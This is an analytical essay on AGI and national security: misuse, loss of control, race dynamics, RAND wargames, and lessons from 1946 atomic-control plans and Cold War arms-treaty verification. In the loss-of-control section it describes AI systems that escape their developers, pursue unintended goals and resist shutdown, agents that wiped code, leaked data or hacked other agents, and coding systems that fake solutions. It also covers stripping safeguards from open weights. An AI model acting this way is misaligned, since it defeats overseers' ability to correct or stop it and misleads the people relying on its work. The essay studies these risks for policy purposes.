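AI companies can refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious users as long as a model runs on their own computers. They lose that control when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. Open-weight models trail the leading ones by only three to eight months, so safeguards on the leading models delay misuse by months rather than years, although the delay for a particular dangerous skill may be longer or shorter than for general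 ability. Brundage wants governments to lengthen the delay by setting standards for testing models before release, while society improves its defences.

Fearon expects this problem to be worse than any new military advantage a great power might gain. He also counts propaganda as a danger, because small groups could use AI to spread distrust until a society can no longer act together, even against the other threats.

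### AI systems that act on their own

AGI could also be dangerous when nobody means to misuse it. Mitre imagines a system with advanced programming skills that escapes from its developers' computers and operates across the internet. If its goals differ from those its designers intended, it may do harm that nobody ordered. It may also resist attempts to switch it off, because it could not pursue its goals then. People would then have lost control of it, meaning they could no longer correct or stop it.

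Other writers use "loss of control" more loosely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions and found that experts do not even agree on whether people could regain control afterwards. They distinguish three degrees by how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop:

- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience, which people can contain fairly easily.
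- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage, which people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction.

The misbehaviour that AI agents have shown so far has mostly been deviation. Jackson lists news reports of agents that wiped companies' code, leaked sensitive information or hacked other agents inside the same firm. Brundage describes coding systems that sometimes produce work designed to look like a solution instead of solving the problem. Such cheating is better evidence for Mitre's scenario than an accidental deletion, because it shows that training can reward a system for something its designers did not want, but a system that cheats this way is still very far from one that nobody can stop.

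An AI system can do great harm only if it has access to the right tools and networks, and people decide how much access to give it. Stix and colleagues at Apollo therefore mainly advise giving each system only the access that its task requires. But they expect commercial and military pressure to widen access until some systems could cause a disaster if anything went wrong. An ordinary malfunction could then be enough, even if researchers had found a reliable way to give AI the right goals. Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely any particular disaster is.

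A 2026 survey of companies that already use AI, cited by Jackson, provides some evidence of this pressure. Almost a quarter said they were making at least moderate use of AI agents, but only one in five said they had a mature system for governing them.

### Instability on the way to AGI

The fifth problem could arise even if nobody builds AGI. Suppose a government believes that the first country to build it will dominate the rest, and that a rival is close. The security dilemma then pushes that government to build up its forces, take more risks with its own AI or consider attacking first. Mitre argues that governments' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as its capabilities. Moltke's argument for an early war in 1914 rested on a similar fear about Russian rearmament.

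This makes Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons less reassuring. Karl Mueller, a strategist who also contributed to the joint volume, notes that even if a disarming first strike is a fantasy, a government that fears one could still start a war to prevent it. Leaders would have to believe Fearon's argument for it to prevent such a war.

RAND researchers have also studied the race with game theory. The scores for states A and B form a prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle that RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) traces to the organisation's work in the 1950s. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China in the same way. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the model predicts that the two countries will sabotage each other. Adding wonder weapons or the possibility of a first strike makes matters worse.

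The results of such a model depend on the scores its author chooses, and the score for being first is the most doubtful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making America's AI industry more resilient, so that rivals have less to gain by attacking it.

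### Is the race or the waiting more dangerous?

Contributors to the joint volume disagree about whether a faster race would make this instability worse. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the greatest danger is a long "pre-AGI zone", when everyone expects powerful AI but nobody knows how close anyone else is. She compares this to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through repeated crises, including over Berlin and Cuba. AI is even harder to observe than missiles, because much of the progress is in code and data.

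Kreps would therefore prefer AGI to arrive quickly, provided governments can see some evidence of each other's progress, such as test results and the scale of training. She thinks AGI might then help prevent wars. A government could use it to forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and rivals with similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other.

Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it encourages companies to neglect safety. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Outside testers had days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

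He also fears a "flash war", a military version of the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated systems escalate a conflict before anyone understands what is happening. The Cold War became more stable only after years of diplomacy, and he doubts there will be as much time with AI.

Part of the disagreement is about dates. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. The rapid improvement in hacking between 2025 and 2026 fits his forecast better than hers.

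To compare the two positions with invented numbers, suppose a slow approach to AGI takes ten years, with a 2 percent chance of a major war each year. The total risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 percent. A race that reaches AGI in four years lowers the total to 15 percent if the yearly risk rises to 4 percent, but raises it to 22 percent if the yearly risk rises to 6 percent. Kreps is right only if racing shortens the dangerous period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk, and if the danger falls once AGI arrives.

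Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, which she concedes is a prisoner's dilemma too, since a country that reveals its progress may fall behind one that hides it. A race makes this worse by giving both sides more to hide. Brundage therefore has the stronger case about a race between rivals as suspicious of each other as the United States and China. But slowing down in secret would not solve the problem Kreps describes, because neither side could tell whether the other had slowed down.

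### Why easing one problem can worsen another

In a June 2025 talk, recorded in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warned that progress on one problem could unintentionally make another worse. Suppose an American company has finished training a powerful model and is six months ahead of its closest Chinese competitor. Full safety testing would take five months and cut the lead to one. The US government, worried about a Chinese wonder weapon, wants to keep a lead of at least four months. That leaves the company only two months for testing, which raises the chance of losing control of the model.

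The government could instead spend money to lengthen the lead. The Chinese government would then see its rival pulling away and might cut its own testing or consider sabotage, so instability would increase.

If the company publishes the model's weights to calm these fears, Chinese researchers can use and examine the model instead of guessing what it can do. Kreps supports open-weight models partly for this reason. But criminals and terrorists get the model on the same day. Keeping the weights secret delays misuse, but the rival still has to guess what the model can do.

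Some of Mitre's own advice involves the same difficulty. In a video released with his testimony, Mitre recommended that the government look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and plan for a loss of control. The search might protect the United States from a surprise, but China would have a reason to begin its own if it found out.

### The "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has put officials in imaginary crises to try to find out how they would handle such choices. In a typical "Day After AGI" exercise, ten to 16 people spend two hours playing senior members of the US National Security Council. They receive news of a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and discuss what to recommend to the president. They then learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse, and discuss it again. Notetakers record which judgments shaped their choices and what plans or abilities they wished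 the government had. By October 2025 RAND had run 52 of these exercises using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, one of its researchers. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

One scenario begins with intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within a year. An American company then announces that it has passed what it regards as the threshold for AGI and asks the government for help. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of this scenario. Players who believed that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players also wanted a way to check the technical claims of both China and the company,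 because their choices depended on whether those claims were true.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another scenario, in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. The players' response depended heavily on who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan. If an AI system had acted on its own, they wanted China's help at once to secure networks and stop it spreading. They could not do both, so they looked for measures that would help in either case, such as protecting vital infrastructure and isolating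 data centres that the attackers might have entered.

The exercise usefully illustrates how a shared danger can look like an attack, but it is weak evidence of what governments would do. Only 17 of the 50 participants in the four runs were current or former government officials; the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise could not show whether China would have agreed to help. The cause was also confirmed to the players after a week, and a real government might wait much longer.

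In the biological exercises, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups try to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues found that participants' top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. RAND has also used the method in Europe, where senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had to respond to criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

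### Which problems rivals share

Decisive weapons and shifts in national power set rivals against each other, because one state's advantage is the other's disadvantage. Misuse by non-experts and loss of control threaten both sides. Fearon thinks the United States and China could share an interest in keeping AI-enabled weapons away from terrorists, although the civilian value of the same technology would make this extremely difficult. Brundage argues that neither country wants the other to lose control of its AI. He compares this with nuclear command systems, which each side would generally prefer the other to keep secure.

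Instability involves both shared and conflicting interests. Neither country would benefit from a war that began by mistake, but each has reasons to race, keep secrets and prepare to strike first. An agreement to limit military AI might help, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the joint volume that civilian and military AI are too intertwined for inspectors to check compliance without seeing military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware or a watermark that others can check. Companies might join to gain access to valuable markets. But a state planning to cheat could use an unmarked civilian system for military purposes.

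Like most of Danzig's safety measures, protecting model weights from theft and keeping AI agents under control require less inspection. RAND's China researchers, quoted in its newsletter, want the two governments to start building a basis for cooperation now. The Los Angeles scenario supports starting early, because the players needed China's help when they were least sure that China had not attacked them.

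## The 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy

In 1946, while only the United States had the atomic bomb, governments tried to arrange in advance the kind of help from rivals that RAND's players wanted in the middle of a crisis. The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada had called for international control of atomic energy in November 1945, and in January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly created a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission to propose a system. The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a plan, and neither took effect.

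### Why a ban with inspectors seemed hopeless

The American government needed a position to take to the Commission. A committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, gave most of the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity project, chaired the group. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three industrial executives. In about seven weeks they wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

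The consultants unanimously rejected their first idea as unworkable, which was for countries to promise not to build bombs and for inspectors to check that they kept the promise. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owner meant to do with the product. One type of enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments, and few able scientists would want a job that dreary. Inspectors would also fall behind the science and would not know how to look for a factory that used a principle new to them. Each country would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to cheat too.

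### How the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have worked

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work away from countries. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would control the world's uranium and run all the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually build power stations with fuel leased from the Authority.

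This changes what an inspector has to prove. If an inspector finds an enrichment plant under a simple ban, the owner can reply that it makes fuel, and its purpose is then in dispute. Under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, no country may have such a plant, so its existence is itself a violation and warns other countries. Barnard and colleagues called this a "danger signal". They thought a secret programme would need so many forbidden operations, from the mine to the bomb, that no country could hide it.

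The scheme relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so an authority that controlled uranium would control every later stage of producing atomic energy. The consultants remarked that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron, a situation close to Bostrom's "easy nukes".

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the army of the country around them. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others could seize theirs, and nobody would gain much of a head start. This would have protected only the countries that had plants, and it would have let a government that broke the agreement build a bomb sooner. American officials estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years, while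 one that seized a working plant might need 12 months or less. The consultants accepted a shorter race so that it would start in full view and from roughly equal positions.

The plan's weakest part was the consultants' technical proposal to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel, mixed with a substance that would make it unsuitable for bombs. They admitted that a country could remove the substance, and guessed that turning the fuel from one reactor into a few weapons would take two or three years. Within a fortnight of the report's publication, doubts about denaturing led the government to convene a group of Manhattan Project scientists, as the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) records. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) calls denaturing a speculative fix that never worked out. Without it, many ordinary power stations would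 have counted as dangerous, and the Authority would have had to own far more of the industry.

### Baruch's version and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He presented his own version on 14 June 1946 in a speech that Atomic Archive reproduces in full as *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

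Baruch kept the Authority but made two important changes. The first was to have the treaty itself fix penalties, with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The consultants had wanted early warning and left the response to governments. The Soviet Union and the other four great powers could veto punishment in the Security Council, but Baruch insisted that no veto should apply to atomic violations.

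The second change was to when the United States would stop making bombs, which the consultants had deliberately left open. Under Baruch's plan, production would stop only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Meanwhile, one of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's.

Acheson and the commentator Walter Lippmann thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission, and if they were unwilling to fight, changing the voting rule wouldn't change that. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and suggest that Baruch had praised ending the veto so strongly in public that he could no longer give it up in negotiations.

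Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a convention against making, keeping or using atomic weapons, and would destroy their stocks within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. The Commission would study how to share scientific information and how to supervise the ban, and the veto would remain. A secret cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) reports that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico all spoke in support of Baruch that day.

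The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, objected that prohibitions alone had a poor record. According to a press report in Papers Past, *Soviet's Proposal*, he pointed out that thirty countries had signed a 1925 ban on using gas or bacteria in war, yet the major powers had kept researching such weapons and built up large stocks. The example is weaker than it sounds because the 1925 agreement banned only use, but it does show that promising not to use these weapons had not persuaded the major powers to give them up.

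### The vote of December 1946

In the autumn of 1946 the Soviet Union moved towards accepting inspection, at least on paper. The historian David Holloway uses Stalin's files to describe this change in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center. In October a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway does not take this as a sign that Stalin wanted an agreement or thought one possible.

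At the end of December, ten members of the Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto made adoption impossible. Talks continued, but according to OSTI's *International control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the plan was dead by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe report that there were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons in 1959.

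### Why the plans failed

Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, observed that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium resources. Baruch was asking Stalin to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan.

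Dividing the plan into stages did not solve this. The United States could have given up its bombs a few at a time and stopped if the Soviet Union cheated, but the Soviet Union could not have taken back the locations of its mines and laboratories once it had revealed them. Gromyko's proposed sequence had the reverse fault, since it would have removed the American bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

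Agreeing on whether the ban or the controls came first would probably not have been enough to secure a deal in 1946. According to a chronology from the Eisenhower Library, in the nuclear archive of ICAAD, the Soviet Union offered in January 1952 to let the ban and the controls begin at the same time, but still insisted that the control body not interfere in countries' domestic affairs. This suggests that the United States and the Soviet Union would have disagreed over access even without the dispute about timing, though the offer is imperfect evidence about 1946 because both countries had bombs by 1952.

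Inspections would have endangered the Soviet Union, because inspectors who could see enough to rule out a secret bomb would also have learned the locations of targets for an American attack. Several American generals favoured using force before the Soviet Union could get atomic weapons, and someone who heard the philosopher Bertrand Russell speak reported that he did too. Zaidi and Dafoe call this conflict between inspection and secrecy a transparency–security trade-off. They find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied the United States without seeming to Stalin like a threat to his state's existence.

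Many American officials also saw little need for a deal. American soldiers were going home, and the bomb seemed the only counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe. Officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and secrecy kept them from knowing how few bombs they had. A January 1946 war plan assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven.

Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Soviet spies were already passing on information from the Manhattan Project, so Stalin had less to gain from an agreement to share science. Historians disagree about how much the discovery of this spying damaged American trust.

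Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, and that clearer policymaking would not have saved them. Success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, or two countries of equal strength. They have much less evidence about the Soviet side than the American, but Stalin's early decision to build a bomb supports their conclusion. Politics stopped the plan before anyone tried international ownership, so the plan's failure is poor evidence about whether such ownership would have worked.

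### What researchers on AI have drawn from the episode

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history for people thinking about the control of AI. They are struck that, within a year of Hiroshima, a proposal that would normally have seemed naive had become official American policy, with support from people who cared mainly about national power. But that support was shallow. Baruch and his team wanted a deal only if the United States made no substantial compromise, and they lost interest when they could not get one on those terms.

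They also warn that experts can waste their influence on the wrong issue. Scientists who favoured international control spent much of 1946 on a domestic dispute over whether civilians or soldiers should run the American programme. Radical ideas opposed to international control can also gain support in the same conditions, as the calls for a preventive attack showed.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI. It defends the comparison against critics who say the technologies are too different, arguing that nuclear history offers a vocabulary for describing rivalry, warnings about what is likely to fail, and proof that governments have taken very ambitious proposals seriously. These uses do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons.

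This defence is fair, but Hatz selected works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, and such works were likely to present the comparison as useful. And although officials once discussed a radical plan, that is weak evidence that they would carry one out.

### How far the comparison holds

The Authority was to own uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which also comes from only a few factories. But according to work that Hatz summarises, chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and the release of a model's weights has no nuclear parallel. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the owner is less likely to notice than if plutonium were missing, and the thief can make many more copies. An authority that controlled chips might therefore stop a country from training a new model but would have much more trouble stopping it from running a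 stolen one.

Another difference is that companies own the leading AI models, so a government that promised them to an international body would first have to buy or seize them. In 1946 the American government controlled the country's bomb factories and could have handed them over. Zaidi and Dafoe expected companies to keep advancing the science whatever governments did. They probably underrated governments, which can forbid training runs at home, but a rival government would still want proof that the companies had obeyed.

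The atomic bomb had also destroyed two cities before the talks began. Nobody on the Commission doubted what it could do, whereas experts still disagree about whether and how AI could cause a catastrophe. Several works in Hatz's review treat this lack of consensus as an obstacle to a similar agreement on AI. The 1946 talks are even less encouraging, because governments agreed about the danger and still failed to agree on a remedy.

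In one respect, an agreement may be easier to reach on AI than it was on atomic energy. The United States had a complete monopoly on atomic weapons in 1946 and had to be persuaded to give it up. Its lead in AI is only a matter of months, which is closer to the equality that Zaidi and Dafoe thought might have made a bargain possible. But in one of the models Hatz reviews, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous because each has a strong reason to cut corners.

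Equality is also harder to preserve in AI than in nuclear weapons. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, extra nuclear weapons add little to its security, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which extra AI capability stops being useful. Placing equal facilities in rival countries would be less reassuring if a small improvement in one could grow into a large advantage.

The breadth of AI's uses makes the Acheson–Lilienthal plan especially hard to apply to it. In 1946 atomic power was still a hope, so closing national plants would have shut down almost no civilian industry. The consultants could also draw a workable, if shifting, line between safe and dangerous plants. With AI, a single data centre can train a model that translates letters and a model that breaks into networks, and one model may do both. Governments could treat a large training run as a warning sign only if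 they banned all such runs outside the international authority, including harmless and profitable ones. They would be giving up far more than anyone would have in 1946.

### Proposals for an international AI agency or laboratory

The most common proposal is for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 and inspects nuclear facilities that countries own. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested something similar for superintelligence in 2023. The IAEA model departs from the 1946 plans, because the consultants had concluded that inspecting national plants was not a sufficient safeguard.

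Most of the analyses that Hatz reviews are cautious about copying the IAEA because the agency has struggled to enforce its own rules, software is harder to track than uranium, and AI may change faster than any agency can respond. In a more hopeful 2023 study, Baker argues that the verification problem could become no larger than those nuclear inspectors have managed before, if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods in time.

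Other proposals would have countries do AI research together in a joint laboratory modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The consultants wanted the people watching for cheats to work at the front of the field, and a joint laboratory would meet that demand very well. But unless its members also closed their own large projects, the laboratory would be one more competitor, and the discovery of a national project would not be a danger signal. The host country could also seize the laboratory. The 1946 solution to that problem was to build similar plants in several countries. For AI, that would mean keeping copies of the model weights in each country, which would give thieves more places to steal them from.

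Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose 2024 work Hatz discusses, go further. They revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control and concede that states would have to give up a great deal of sovereignty. They also offer a milder scheme, based on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only some countries would have advanced AI, with rules on its use and a duty to share the benefits.

One objection is that such a club would protect the countries already ahead. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), also in the review, argue that the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals would see a similar AI plan the same way. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. If so, a comparable bargain on AI may have to wait until both leading powers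 feel vulnerable, and waiting for that would be dangerous.

Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The later history of nuclear weapons supports this, since the United States and the Soviet Union eventually signed treaties that limited their arsenals without abolishing them. But partial limits make the danger signal less simple, because if some facilities are legal, inspectors again have to find out what their owners are doing inside them.

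## US–Soviet arms treaties and the cost of inspection

Between 1963 and 2010 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed arms treaties that were far less ambitious than the plans of 1946. Each treaty limited some weapons or tests and left others alone. The choice depended a good deal on what each government could check without revealing too much to its rival.

### Three inspections a year or seven

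In the mid-1950s, fear of radioactive fallout turned public opinion in many countries against nuclear testing. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to study whether a test ban could be verified. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, they designed a network of 160 to 170 staffed listening posts and ten ships. They expected the network, combined with some on-site inspections, to identify explosions as small as one to five kilotons, well below the roughly 15 kilotons of the Hiroshima bomb. Underground tests were the difficult case because a buried explosion shakes the earth much as a small earthquake does. Inspectors would have to visit the site when instrument readings were not enough to distinguish the two.

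The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing that autumn and began negotiating a treaty. The scientific agreement soon broke down. American delegates reported that the smallest explosion the network could distinguish from an earthquake was about twice as large as the Geneva scientists had thought. They added that a country could cheat by exploding a bomb in a huge cavern, which might weaken the signal a hundredfold or more. Soviet delegates dismissed these claims as an excuse to avoid a treaty, while American opponents of a ban treated them as proof that nobody could verify one.

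By 1961 the dispute centered on the number of inspections. The United States wanted 12 to 20 a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept three. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that, meanwhile, neither side tested for nearly three years, even without a treaty or inspectors. The pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union surprised the American government by beginning a series of 30 atmospheric tests in 60 days. The United States resumed testing within two weeks.

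The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 persuaded Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to try again for a test ban, but a misunderstanding about inspections got in the way. Soviet officials had talked informally with the American negotiator Arthur Dean, without an interpreter, and believed he had offered to settle for two to four inspections. Khrushchev wrote to accept. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. He promised any reasonable safeguard against inspectors spying on the way to a site, and admitted that he did not fully understand why inspections caused Khrushchev such difficulty. The United States made its final reduction, to seven inspections, in February 1963, according to Time's *World test ban chronology*.

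Some participants thought five inspections was the obvious compromise, but the National Academies' account suggests that neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and influential members of Congress. Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his influence with his colleagues to get them to accept three. In July 1963 he withdrew the offer of three, claiming that the West would use the inspections for espionage. About three weeks later the negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The treaty provided for no inspectors, so each side would rely on its national technical means, which are satellites and other intelligence tools that can monitor a rival without its cooperation.

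The number of inspections allowed would affect the chance of catching a secret test. If ten of 100 unexplained Soviet tremors in a year were secret tests, and inspectors chose which tremors to visit at random, three inspections would have a 27 percent chance of finding at least one test, seven a 53 percent chance, and 20 a 90 percent chance. Seismologists can help calculate these chances, but their expertise cannot settle how high a chance is good enough.

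Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification, argued that "adequate" verification is always a political judgement about how much remaining risk to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this argument to the possibility of hiding a nuclear test by muffling the explosion. The effect was real, but how much it mattered in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and what else a cheat would have to hide. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that most favoured the cheat, while supporters emphasised how hard the trick would be to carry out. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) found that technical arguments again served political ends in the 1980s, when the superpowers renegotiated the checks on two later testing treaties.

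The 1963 treaty did a lot for public health but much less to slow the arms race. Fallout began to approach natural levels after it took effect, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, supported the treaty only after the administration accepted four "safeguards" they proposed. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that American officials began preparing a series of more powerful underground tests in the month the treaty was signed.

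### The Coe–Vaynman model

More inspections would have given the United States more assurance and also a better look at the Soviet Union. This transparency–security trade-off is what made inspection so threatening to Stalin in 1946. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a mathematical model of bargaining based on the trade-off. The paper starts from the puzzle that rivals in an arms race seldom agree to limit their arms, even though both would do better with mutual restraint and a state that wants to prove its honesty can let its rival inspect.

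In the model, state A monitors state B, which may arm in secret. In each short period, A can offer B a settlement of their disputes or take costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own. If B accepts the offer, it then decides whether to invest in new weapons. The investment may succeed or fail within that period. Success becomes obvious because B wants to use its new bargaining power, but A may not notice an attempt that has failed so far.

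Under an arms-control deal, B promises not to invest, and A rewards B with better offers. The deal can deter B from secret cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The symbols have these meanings:

- **δ** is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period. It is less than 1, because states prefer benefits sooner.
- **λ** is the chance that an investment in weapons succeeds within one period.
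- **τ** is the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
- **S** is the surplus, meaning everything the two states together save by having a deal. It is also the most that A can afford to offer B for keeping it.
- **k** is what an investment costs B.
- **W** is the value to B of its position once it has the new weapons.
- **V** is the value to B of its position if A catches it and the deal collapses.

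The right-hand side is B's temptation, the expected gain from getting the weapons minus their cost. The left-hand side is the reward B expects to lose. B loses it if the investment succeeds (probability λ), or if the investment fails and A detects it (probability τ(1−λ)).

As an example, let δ = 0.9, S = 1, k = 0.1 and W − V = 3. The table compares two weapons, one that B has a 20 percent chance of completing in each period and one with a 30 percent chance.

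| | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| B's temptation (right-hand side) | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| B's expected loss (left-hand side) | 0.18 + 0.72τ | 0.27 + 0.63τ |
| Lowest τ that deters cheating | 0.36 | 0.70 |

The slightly faster weapon requires almost twice the chance of detection. (The example holds S fixed for simplicity. In the full model, faster arming would also change what each side gets without a deal, and therefore S.)

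Coe and Vaynman call the need for this minimum τ the transparency requirement. If A's satellites and spies are enough to meet it, the two states can make a "closed" deal without inspectors. Otherwise B has to let A see more, which makes the deal "open". With the slower weapon, better satellites that raised τ from 0.3 to 0.4 would be enough for a closed deal.

Openness also has an upper limit, because inspectors learn things that would help A in a war or an arms race. Above some level of τ, the security ceiling, B can no longer rely on A to keep the deal rather than exploit what it has learned, so B would rather keep inspectors out. If the ceiling is 0.5, any level of inspection between 0.36 and 0.5 will support a deal on the slower weapon. No level will support a deal on the faster weapon, even though both states would benefit from the deal and neither has lied.

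In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors could learn only whether B was cheating, even on a weapon that B could build quickly and A could counter only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of the cheating at once and would be no worse off than without a deal. This assumes that A keeps its ability to respond, which it may not if it has closed its own factories in the meantime.

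How much inspection a treaty needs and how much a state will accept both depend on the weapon and the state. Inspectors can watch a few large enrichment plants without seeing much else, whereas a ban on assembling bombs might require them to search many military bases. A limit of 100 bombs needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter much less to a rival that has 100 of its own. This is one reason partial limits succeeded where the plans of 1946 had failed. Dual-use technologies such as biology need more intrusive checks. Secretive governments also lose more from inspection because they have more to hide.

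### Iraq and the interwar navies

Iraq between 1991 and 2003 is the most extreme of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Saddam Hussein's government had stopped its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq had previously deceived American intelligence so well that the United States could not rely on its own monitoring. Outsiders learned much of what they knew about the hidden programmes only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

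The inspectors needed to visit the places Saddam relied on for his safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he also lived in them. The security office in charge of concealing the programmes also protected him. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

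Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the war would not have happened. It is plausible that Iraq would have accepted inspection, but more doubtful that this would have prevented the war, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might have found other reasons to remove him.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new one. The great powers could therefore limit large warships and rely on spies and newspapers to detect violations. Aircraft and armies were harder to limit this way, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army very quickly.

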